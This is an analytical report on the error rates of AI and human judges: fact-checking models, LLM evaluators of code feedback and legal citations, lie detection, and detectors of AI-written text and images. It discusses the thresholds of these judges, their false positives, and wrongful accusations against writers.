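Fact-checkers publish mostly about false claims, so a model trained on their work could learn that the claims it checks are usually false. There is fairly good evidence that judges trained on a labelled set favour its most common label. The systems that Usmanova and colleagues tested generally did so, leaning towards "refuted" on AVeriTeC and, in most cases, towards "supports" on ClimateFEVER. Someone who buys or builds a trained judge should therefore ask what share of its training items were false.

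The idea is plausible for general chatbots, but none of these studies tested it. Llama's tendency to refute climate claims fits it, since the model was not trained on that set. Devasier also suggests that LLaDA-8B relied on such an assumption when the signs of support were weak. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models on text with different shares of false claims, or at least present the same sentences once as claims awaiting a fact-check and once as lines from an encyclopedia.

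### News from after the model's training

A model may call a true report false because the event happened after its training data ended. This probably explains why Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York, one of the chatbot errors listed by Full Fact. Mamdani took office in January 2026. Gemini's denial of the market-fire footage, on the same list, must have another cause, since the fire was in 2020, long before the model's training ended.

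Saju and colleagues looked at the question on a larger scale, with 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Accuracy was mostly no lower on claims made after a model's training data ended, and often it was higher:

| Model | Earlier claims | Later claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 68.6% |

The models could still be denying real news, because the figures combine true and false claims. If 80% of the later claims were false, a judge that rejected everything unfamiliar would score 80%. Because a later claim can also concern an old event, the researchers picked out 1,970 claims about events after the models' training. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 917 of them and was right 83.5% of the time. It evidently often declines to judge recent events, which is better than denying them, but the paper again does not separate the true claims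 from the false ones. To measure denial, a tester needs true claims about events after the model's training and should record denials and abstentions separately.

### The language of refutations

Refutations may also be easier to recognise than confirmations. In Devasier's experiment, words such as "hoax" and "satire" still revealed a refutation after the masking, while a word like "confirmed" became ambiguous without its context. Texts that support a claim tend to hedge, with phrases like "evidence suggests". LLaDA-8B followed refuting justifications 85.6% of the time and supporting ones only 26.6%.

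This explanation is a reasonable guess about one model in an unusual test. The masking may have created much of the difference, and Devasier did not try more softly worded refutations or more plainly worded confirmations. If it is right, the explanation should matter mainly for judges that read other people's arguments, such as articles found by a web search, and it would not explain why a judge rejects a true claim it sees on its own.

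### Prompts that invite suspicion

A prompt can bias a judge towards calling claims false, whatever they say. The best evidence comes from a related task. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested how well ten models confirmed claims that the prompt had already stated. When the prompt told the models not to fact-check, accuracy on factual claims rose for every type of verb tested. Accuracy on false claims also rose, because confirming them was the right answer too. The instruction seems to have made the models more likely to agree with claims in general. In real fact-checking, a judge with that tendency would reject fewer true claims but probably accept more false ones.

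Most fact-checking tests don't measure how the prompt's wording affects the verdicts. Usmanova and colleagues told the Llama models that they were expert fact-checking assistants and used a single prompt for each dataset, so nobody can tell how much that role contributed to the refutations. A simple way to find out would be to rerun both the true and the false items with a neutral instruction, such as "decide whether this statement is accurate".

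A judge can also apply a stricter standard of truth than its users do. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two language models checked claims that another model had written from tables of figures. The claims contained numbers rounded to sound natural. Llama 3.3 70B called a claim false if it contained any rounding, and the researchers had to change the prompt to allow small differences. Most of the claims that the second judge, Qwen3, called false also differed from the table only by rounding. The person who commissions the check should decide whether "about 30%" is false when the figure in the table is 29.6%, and the prompt should state that decision before anyone counts errors.

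## Recognising a judge that approves too much

Judges that review the work of AI models often approve too much. They accept nearly all of the sound work but also most of the faulty work. Their overall accuracy can still look good if the test contains little faulty work.

### Feedback on 366 student programs

Jain and colleagues gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs from a high-school programming course. Each model corrected the programs and wrote feedback on particular lines. All 14 models then labelled every piece of feedback, including their own, "valid" or "invalid". Human experts labelled the feedback from six models, nearly 6,000 pieces. They counted a piece as invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or described code that was not in the student's program. About 7.6% of these pieces were invalid.

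Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Valid feedback is the true class here, so these judges had a false-positive rate below 4% and a detection rate below 25%. The next table shows how the accuracy of a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% depends on the mix:

| Share of valid items | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything |
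|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 32% | 10% |

On the six labelled sets, this judge would be about 91% accurate, while a program that approved everything would be 92% accurate. The judge is still somewhat useful, because its Youden's J is 21 points and the program's is zero.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, less than any other judge. Its Youden's J is 37 points, well above the typical judge's, but its accuracy on this mix would be only about 81%, so a developer who chose a judge by accuracy would probably have rejected it.

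The prompt may have made the judge more permissive, because it described the feedback as coming from a teaching assistant and its worked example showed valid feedback. Rerunning the test with an invalid example would show how much the choice of example mattered.

### Why bad models look almost as good as good ones

Developers use such judges to decide whether to switch to a new model, and a permissive judge makes the candidates look alike. If a share g of a model's answers is valid, the judge in the table will approve this share of them:

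approved = g × 96% + (1 − g) × 75%

A model with 90% valid answers gets 94% approval, and one with 50% valid answers gets 85.5%. The judge shrinks every difference between models by a factor equal to its Youden's J, here 0.21, so a real difference of 40 points becomes 8.4. Its leniency also raises the worse model's score far more.

### Vetoes and calibration

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies and measured each by how closely it estimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, slightly worse than approving everything, which would have been off by at most 13.5.

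Approving too much did not cause these largest errors. The worst single judge underestimated the valid share for one model, putting it at 75.2% when the experts put it at 92.8%. Judges also failed to return a usable label 9.7% of the time, and repairing many of those gaps cut the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points.

The first remedy was a veto, which rejected a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges labelled it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in the estimated share fell to 2.8 points.

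That error is small partly because the mix of valid and invalid feedback happened to make the veto's mistakes nearly cancel out. At those rates, the veto rejected about 140 of the 453 invalid pieces in the six labelled sets and about 250 of the 5,520 valid ones. The number of rejections, 390, was close to the number of invalid pieces, but only 36% of the rejections were right. If half of the feedback had been invalid, the same veto would have put the valid share at 82%, an error of 32 points. No voting rule could have caught every invalid piece, since more than a quarter of them got past all 14 judges.

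The second remedy was a regression that estimated the judges' error rates and the models' quality together. It fitted 14 valid shares and 28 judge rates to how often each judge approved each model's feedback, while staying close to any available human labels. The labels are essential because good feedback and lenient judges both produce high approval rates. Without labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points. With one fully labelled set, it was as accurate as the veto, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

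The 1.2-point error makes the regression look better than it was. It is an average over six tests, each fitting the regression on five sets and testing it on the sixth, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is its worst result on any set. The six models were also so similar that assuming each was as good as the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have been off by only 2.3 points on average.

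Labelling five sets took about 200 hours, according to AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it reviews, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes.

### Legal claims that the source never mentions

Permissiveness also depends on what is wrong with the false items. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in brackets, such as "holding that the offence qualifies for bail". In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether seven language models could check such explanations against the cited court decision. They built 3,396 claims from recent decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals. The cited decision supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half and did not contain the remaining quarter. Each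 model received the full decision and one claim.

| Claim | Judged supported | Judged refuted | Judged not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Absent | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

These judges were far better than those in the programming study, but they accepted absent claims, which had no support, more than three times as often as contradicted ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8% of absent claims and 4.4% of contradicted ones. A tester who used only contradicted claims would have concluded that Llama caught over 95% of false citations.

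The hardest absent claims to label were those that falsely said the decision cited a particular precedent. The models labelled only 72% of these correctly on average, and Llama only 24%. The best judge overall, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of absent claims, but it was used in building the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

Some of the labels are debatable. One "absent" claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision did not use those words but cited the section of New York traffic law that covers this offence. Demir and Canbaz count "supported" as an error because the model relied on outside legal knowledge, though a lawyer might well accept the description. They found this pattern among the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Those 27 claims account for at most 170 of the roughly 900 times a model accepted an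 absent claim, so they do not explain most of the problem.

### True and false claims in invented news stories

A judge can be more accurate on true items without approving many false ones. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, asked language models to write news stories containing errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They split the stories into separate claims and asked models to check them. The following results are for GPT-4o judging 165 true and 532 false claims from its own stories:

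| GPT-4o's answer | True claims | False claims | True claims, with web search | False claims, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 39% | 68% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| No verdict | 11% | 56% | 18% | 16% |

Without search, GPT-4o was right about true claims more than twice as often as about false ones. But it accepted only 5% of the false claims and gave no verdict on most of the other false claims. Among the claims it judged, it accepted 12% of the false ones and flagged 3% of the true ones, so it leaned mildly towards approval.

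Yao and colleagues suggest that true claims were easier to judge because they were more likely to appear in the training data. This seems plausible, since a true claim in an invented story is often a background fact, such as a tennis player's nationality, while a false one may concern an event that nobody has written about. The two groups therefore differ in difficulty as well as in truth, so the gap in accuracy is weak evidence of a bias towards "true".

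Web search closed the gap, mainly because it led GPT-4o to give more verdicts. It also raised the share of true claims that the model labelled false from 2% to 15%. When the search found nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict about two times in three. Yao and colleagues suspect that the model treated empty results as a sign that the claim was false.

### People who presume honesty

Psychologists and communication researchers knew about permissive judges long before language models existed. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a review by Bond and DePaulo, combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. The participants classified 54% of statements correctly, barely better than guessing, and recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

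Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains this with truth-default theory. Most people are honest most of the time, so listeners save effort by believing what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. This usually works but leaves them open to the occasional lie. Levine defines truth bias in *Deception and Deception Detection* as the share of messages that a person judges honest, and the veracity effect as the resulting higher accuracy on truths than on lies. He documented the effect with Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack in 1999.

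Park and Levine then proposed a model that predicts people's accuracy from the share of statements that are honest, using the same weighted average as for any other judge. With the rates from the 2006 review, people would be 48% accurate if one statement in ten were honest, 54% if half were, and 60% if nine in ten were.

The formula must hold if the two rates stay the same, but they might change if hearing many lies makes people suspicious. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with a total of 568 people. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest statements, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched, so listeners apparently adjusted little to the share of lies.

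Researchers disagree about the explanation. According to interpersonal deception theory, which treats lying as a process between two people, listeners can sense when someone is lying to them. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to a 2015 critique, defends Park and Levine's model against this view. Either way, experiments in this field usually use equal numbers of lies and truths, so they do not measure people's accuracy in everyday conversation, where lies are probably much rarer.

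People's reluctance to suspect a lie may also affect how they use an AI judge. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people statements to assess, along with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the more people disagreed with it, especially when it was "deceptive". A reviewer who can overrule an AI judge may therefore let through some of the lies it catches.

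### Do language models presume honesty?

AI judges sometimes approve too much, but the bias can easily reverse. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models 700 statements from five earlier studies, including hotel reviews, trial testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each prompt described one of seven theories of lying, and half of the runs also included passages from the relevant research.

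Across all 39,200 judgments, the models were 54.6% accurate and called 58.3% of the statements truthful. Since 59.4% of the statements were truthful, this shows little presumption of honesty. The models recognised about 61% of truths and 45% of lies, close to the human figures. A judge that answered "truthful" at random 58% of the time would have recognised 58% of truths and 42% of lies.

The theory in the prompt made a much bigger difference to the bias than to accuracy:

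| Theory in the prompt | Statements called truthful | Truths recognised | Lies caught | Accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% | 1.5 points |
| Details and complications | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 58.8% | 19.4 points |
| Verifiability approach | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% | 17.7 points |

The second theory holds that honest accounts contain more detail and complications, and the third that honest people offer details someone could check. With truth-default theory, the models had the second-highest accuracy of the seven but almost no ability to tell truths from lies. They scored well because most of the statements were truthful. The models called 88% of the statements truthful with or without the research passages, so a summary of the theory was enough to produce the bias.

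The bias could also reverse depending on the kind of statement. When the prompt summarised interpersonal deception theory but included no research passages, the models called 92% of hotel reviews truthful, although half were fake, so they accepted most of the fakes. With the same prompt, they called only 26% of students' denials in one set of cheating interviews truthful. In fact 84% were, so the models judged most of the honest students to be lying.

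Earlier results summarised by Markowitz and Levine also differ. In a 2024 study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard called almost everything truthful, even with a prompt meant to make them suspicious. In a 2025 study, Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned towards "truthful" on people's opinions of their friends and towards "deceptive" on videos of interviews about cheating. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference, so not every change to a prompt changes the bias.

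Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a statement and recorded whether they believed it. An argument for something true counted as deceptive if its writer thought it was false. Language models, including larger ones, called most of the arguments truthful. When asked to reason step by step, they leaned towards "deceptive" instead. Song and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step reasoning usually made models more likely to answer "no".

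The models' explanations suggest why they believed so many statements. They often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, which fails when somebody argues for a fact they don't believe. Detecting lies therefore differs from checking facts, and a judge's bias on one task may not carry over to the other.

### Which tasks go with which bias

The next table compares error rates from this chapter's studies with those from two studies that showed a sceptical bias. A permissive judge has the larger figure in the last column.

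| Task and judge | True items flagged | False items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on student code, most of 14 models (Jain and colleagues) | under 4% | over 75% |
| Hotel reviews, four models (Markowitz and Levine) | 1% | 84% |
| Legal claims absent from the source, seven models (Demir and Canbaz) | 2% | 15% |
| News claims with web search, GPT-4o (Yao and colleagues) | 15% | 13% |
| Yes-or-no statements with a passage, GPT-4 (Song and colleagues) | 26% | 18% |
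| Real peer reviews, GPT-OSS-120B (Lin and colleagues) | 33% | 0% |
| Students' denials of cheating, four models (Markowitz and Levine) | 75% | 31% |

Judges seem more likely to approve too much when the work is polished and plausible and they have to find the fault themselves. The feedback on student code is the clearest case, because a judge must work out what is wrong with the program before it can tell whether the advice is right. Judges also accept claims that add to a source more readily than claims that contradict it, particularly if the additions match what the model learned in training.

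Judges are more often sceptical when a claim is short and the model can't confirm it from memory, or when a search returns partial evidence or none. Reasoning step by step can also make a judge more sceptical, as can a setting that suggests wrongdoing, such as an interview about cheating.

These patterns have exceptions. Peer reviews are also polished work with hidden faults, yet GPT-OSS-120B flagged a third of the sound ones. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error, missing 78% of the reviews with planted errors. Missing evidence seems to have made some fact-checking systems reject true claims, but the legal judges accepted absent claims almost three times as often as they called them refuted.

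Most comparisons between tasks also differ in model, prompt and kind of error, so they cannot show which feature caused the bias. The evidence about instructions is stronger, because Markowitz and Levine gave the same statements to the same models and changed only the theory and the research passages. The share of statements that the models called truthful ranged from 32% to 88%. Anyone who changes a judge's prompt should therefore measure both error rates again, even if the model and the task stay the same.

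## Checking detectors of AI-made text and images against human work

For detectors of AI-made content, the true items are human writing and real photographs, and a false positive can lead to a wrongful accusation. The best text detectors now produce very few false positives in published tests, but the rate depends heavily on the detector, its threshold and the kind of writing.

### From a score to a verdict

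Most detectors score each item on how AI-like it is. Some, such as the commercial text detector Pangram, learn from examples labelled human or AI. Others use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to be predictable, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Binoculars, a free detector, divides the perplexity by a baseline that it calculates with a pair of language models. A tester can also ask a chatbot what share of a text AI produced.

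The threshold fixes both error rates at once, because a stricter one protects more human authors but lets more AI text through.

A detector's score is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". That number could be the probability that AI wrote the essay or the share of the essay that looks AI-written. Neither measures how often the detector flags honest students.

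### Why researchers fix the false-positive rate

Suppose one detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, while another catches 75% and wrongly flags 1%. These figures don't show which is better, because the first might catch only 60% at a threshold strict enough to flag 1% of human texts. Researchers therefore usually fix the false-positive rate, often at 1% or 5%, and compare detection rates. For a 1% rate, they score a set of human texts, find the threshold that only 1% of them exceed, and count how many AI texts exceed it. This also lets a university or newspaper decide in advance how many wrongful accusations it can tolerate.

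A score averaged over all thresholds can hide how well a detector works when it is set to flag few human texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on RAID, a public collection of human and AI texts. Given one human text and one AI text, an open version of Pangram scored the AI text higher 94% of the time, and no other open detector exceeded 87%. But at thresholds meant to flag 1% of human texts, open Pangram caught 72% of AI texts and Binoculars caught 73%.

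### Two early warnings

OpenAI released a detector of AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of low accuracy. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that it caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, even though the company had set the threshold to keep false positives low. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. They caught up to 100% of 31 admissions essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 68% of the scientific abstracts it wrote.

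### Recent tests on human writing

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written. Pangram flagged none as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. One researcher works for Pangram's developer and another for Google DeepMind, but other teams also found low false-positive rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, checked Pangram and GPTZero on human texts from RAID, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* checked both detectors on applications from before ChatGPT.

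| Test | Detector | Human work wrongly flagged | AI text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 documents | 97% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 documents | 97% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 web pages | about 87% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 texts | 100% |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* | GPTZero, high confidence | 0.8% of applicants | not measured |
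| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* | Pangram 3.1 | 0.3% of applicants | not measured |

The zeros in the table are stronger evidence when more documents were tested. With no errors in 9,687 documents, the real error rate for similar documents is probably below 0.04%, but with none in 200, it could be as high as 1.8%. The 87% is calculated from how closely Pangram 4 and the open version agreed on RAID, whose AI texts mostly come from older models.

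The admissions figures are higher partly because they count applicants rather than essays. Each applicant submitted five essays and was counted if any one of them was flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of essays, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of honest applicants. Counting "mixed" as AI matters even more, as with GPTZero. It raises Pangram's rate from 0.3% of applicants to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

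They found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. The 61% from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to today's leading detectors. Most of the seven that Liang and colleagues tested relied on GPT-2, a much older language model, and seem to have flagged text for its plain vocabulary. The average flag rate for the TOEFL essays fell to 12% after ChatGPT enriched their wording, and the rate for the American essays rose from 5% to 57% after ChatGPT simplified them. Anyone using a detector based on perplexity should still test it on plain prose.

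A good result for one chatbot doesn't mean another will do as well. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 flagged none of the texts written entirely by humans, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, flagged 14%.

Old texts are convenient as human samples because their authors could not have used ChatGPT, but a model might classify them as human because of their dates. An early date appeared as a reason in 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations of fully human texts. To check whether dates decided the verdicts, the researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. Opus, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini each changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose, no more than when they were run twice on the same documents.

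Detectors are harder to test on recent human writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and other models flagged up to 5%. Some of those articles may have been AI-written. Because Pangram supplied the labels, the test could not reveal Pangram's false positives.

### When a 1% threshold gives 4.5%

A detector threshold set on one kind of human writing may produce a different false positive rate on another. Visokay and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, then ran the detectors on more than a million English web pages from before 2022 and counted every flag as a false positive.

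| Human-written pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Pages partly in English | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Binoculars wrongly flagged short pages five times as often as long ones, which fits the common view that short text is the main danger. Open Pangram, however, made most of its errors on long pages. Its false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the prose. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged none of the pages in its sample that the open version had flagged, so neither version's error rate can be used as an estimate of the other's.

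The problem is worse in languages that the developers neglected. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. TMR RoBERTa, which anyone can download, flagged 81.4% of human passages as AI-made. It tended to give human text higher AI scores than machine text, so changing the threshold would not make it useful. Another model, mDeBERTa, ranked the two kinds of text well but flagged 7.6% of human test passages and 10.3% of human web text at its default threshold, so a better threshold could help.

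After the researchers recalibrated detectors that needed no training examples by setting their thresholds on Kazakh human text, false-positive rates stayed between 0.6% and 1.4%, but the detectors missed much of the machine text. An institution can measure a detector's false-positive rate on old, genuine work from its own writers, but it also needs AI-written samples of the same kind to learn whether the detector still detects AI-written text.

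### Human writing that AI has polished

Many people write a text themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after an AI model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, report that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of letters to a dermatology journal after AI had polished them for readability, regardless of the authors' language background.

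These flags are correct if the detector is meant to enforce a ban on all use of AI, but wrong if the ban covers only texts that AI wrote. Definitions of AI text also differ. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any text passed through a language model as AI prose, and in one of them the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

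People also write up a chatbot's ideas in their own words. In the sample of 860 documents, Pangram flagged 4% of such stories, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 44%. A tester should report polished texts and texts based on AI ideas as separate groups, because counting either group as human or AI changes an error rate even when the detector stays the same.

### Synthetic documents and real ones

Image detectors do much worse on pictures of documents. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fifteen general-purpose models and six specialised detectors could tell AI-made images from real ones. It used 600 fake notices, receipts, certificates, charts and screenshots made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and 450 real images of the same kinds. The table shows some of the results.

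| Judge | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Fakes caught with at most 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI (specialised) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 2.2% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5V Turbo | 59.7% | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| AI-vs-Real (specialised) | 78.7% | 69.1% | 2.5% |
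| Llama-3.2-11B | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0% |

Llama flagged nearly as many real images as fake ones and caught no fakes under the 5% limit, yet a test on fakes alone would have ranked it first. Apart from the two Claude models, no general-purpose model caught more than 13% of fakes under that limit. Newer versions have replaced many of these models, so the ranking is dated.

The last column shows the share of fakes each judge caught while flagging at most 5% of real images. If a judge already met that limit, Yang and colleagues kept its original detection rate. Otherwise, they raised the confidence it needed for a flag until it did. GPT-5.4 flagged 2.4% of real images and might have caught more fakes if they had loosened its threshold to allow 5%, so its low score partly reflects how strict it was.

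A detector can also score 0% because its confidence scores are poor. GPT-4o flagged 20.7% of the fakes and 9.6% of the real images, but it also scored 0% under the limit. Many of its flags probably had about the same high confidence, so no threshold would remove half of the false alarms and still keep some of the correct flags.

With 450 real images, the test can show only roughly whether a detector meets the 5% limit. Claude Opus 4.6 raised 18 false alarms, a rate of 4.0%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6.2%. The real images came from web searches, and the researchers altered some to look like faxes, crops or photographs of screens, which made them more like the fakes. They may still differ from the images a newsroom or an insurer receives.

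People did no better. Twenty university students judged a sample of the images, with five students judging each one. By majority vote, they caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real images, so a quick look by a person is a weak safeguard against a detector's mistakes. Even wrongly flagging 5% of real images is too high a rate for accusations, since most flags would be wrong if forgeries were rare.

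### A 98% claim and a regulator

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, a company that advertised its AI text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built or tested the model behind the detector. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The advertised figure came from their tests on academic text, where the model was 98.3% accurate. On other writing, which was most of what Workado's customers submitted, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught 53.2% of AI texts.

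The FTC's case announcement gave the detection rate, 53%, as the product's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human texts, and the complaint gives no false-positive rate. If half of the texts were human and both figures came from the same test, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts. It would then miss nearly half of AI texts but still be far from useless. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was still unsupported for the kind of writing it sold the detector to check.

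The FTC voted 3-0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence and notify customers. None of the announced terms requires it to publish separate error rates for human and AI text. The complaint names a student being wrongly accused of cheating as one possible harm from such tools, and that student would need the error rate for human text.

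### Accusations against writers

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story. Days later, *The Atlantic* published an article suggesting that AI had written it, because the detector Pangram had flagged almost the entire text. Kundizeza denied this. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the prize's organisers spent a month interviewing those involved and examining drafts and timestamps. They found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. Kundizeza said some people still trusted the detector over the investigation.

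*The Atlantic* defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. This is some evidence that the detector does not routinely flag such fiction, but 25 stories without an error are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. The much lower rates from large tests come mainly from other kinds of writing. Drafts and timestamps can also show how this particular story was written, which error rates cannot.

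A similar dispute arose over Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer and regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026), somebody ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, which found at least "some" use of AI in Nazir's story and those of two other writers, a weaker finding than a flag on a whole text. The prize has five regional winners a year, so the check covered about 75 stories. If Pangram wrongly labeled these stories "AI" or "mixed" as often as it did the old admissions essays, it would flag one or two even if AI had written none.

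The Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, and Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that he later won the overall prize. The literary magazine *Granta* had published the regional winners since 2012 but stopped after the accusation. In September, the organisers of France's Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after their own investigation, though he too denied using AI.

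NPR notes that all the accused authors were nonwhite, and that critics ask who decides which texts to check. A detector with the same error rates for every group would still produce more false accusations against a group whose work people checked more often. Someone auditing an organisation's use of a detector should therefore count the checks on each group's work as well as the flags.

### Real photographs called fake

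Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector labelled five apparently real images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials do not prove that all five labels were wrong, and "edited" could cover a minor touch-up as well as an invented scene. Readers who see the label may not notice the difference.

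The five images, like the charity's list of chatbot errors, give no error rate. A tester could measure the false-positive rate by running original camera files through the detector, first untouched and then after ordinary cropping, compression and colour correction. If the detector flagged only the altered copies, routine editing would be causing the false positives.

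## Separating a judge's bias from its ability

A judge's error rates depend on how well it can tell true items from false ones and on its threshold for flagging an item as false. Two equally able judges can therefore score very differently on fakes if their thresholds differ. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of ability and threshold.

### One ability, three thresholds

The theory assumes that each item arouses some amount of suspicion. A detector may report that amount as a score. A chatbot that answers only "true" or "false" gives no score, but a tester can treat its verdicts as if they were based on one.

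False items arouse more suspicion on average, but a strange true story can look more suspicious than a dull fake, so no threshold separates the two kinds perfectly. In the simplest version of the theory, the suspicion scores for each kind form a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge can only guess.

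Suppose d′ is 2, with true items centred on 0 and false items on 2, and the judge flags everything above its threshold:

| Threshold | False items flagged | True items flagged | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 74% |

The judge's ability is the same in every row, yet its score on fakes alone ranges from 50% to 98%. A test on fakes alone would give the highest score to the threshold of 0, at which the judge rejects half of all true items.

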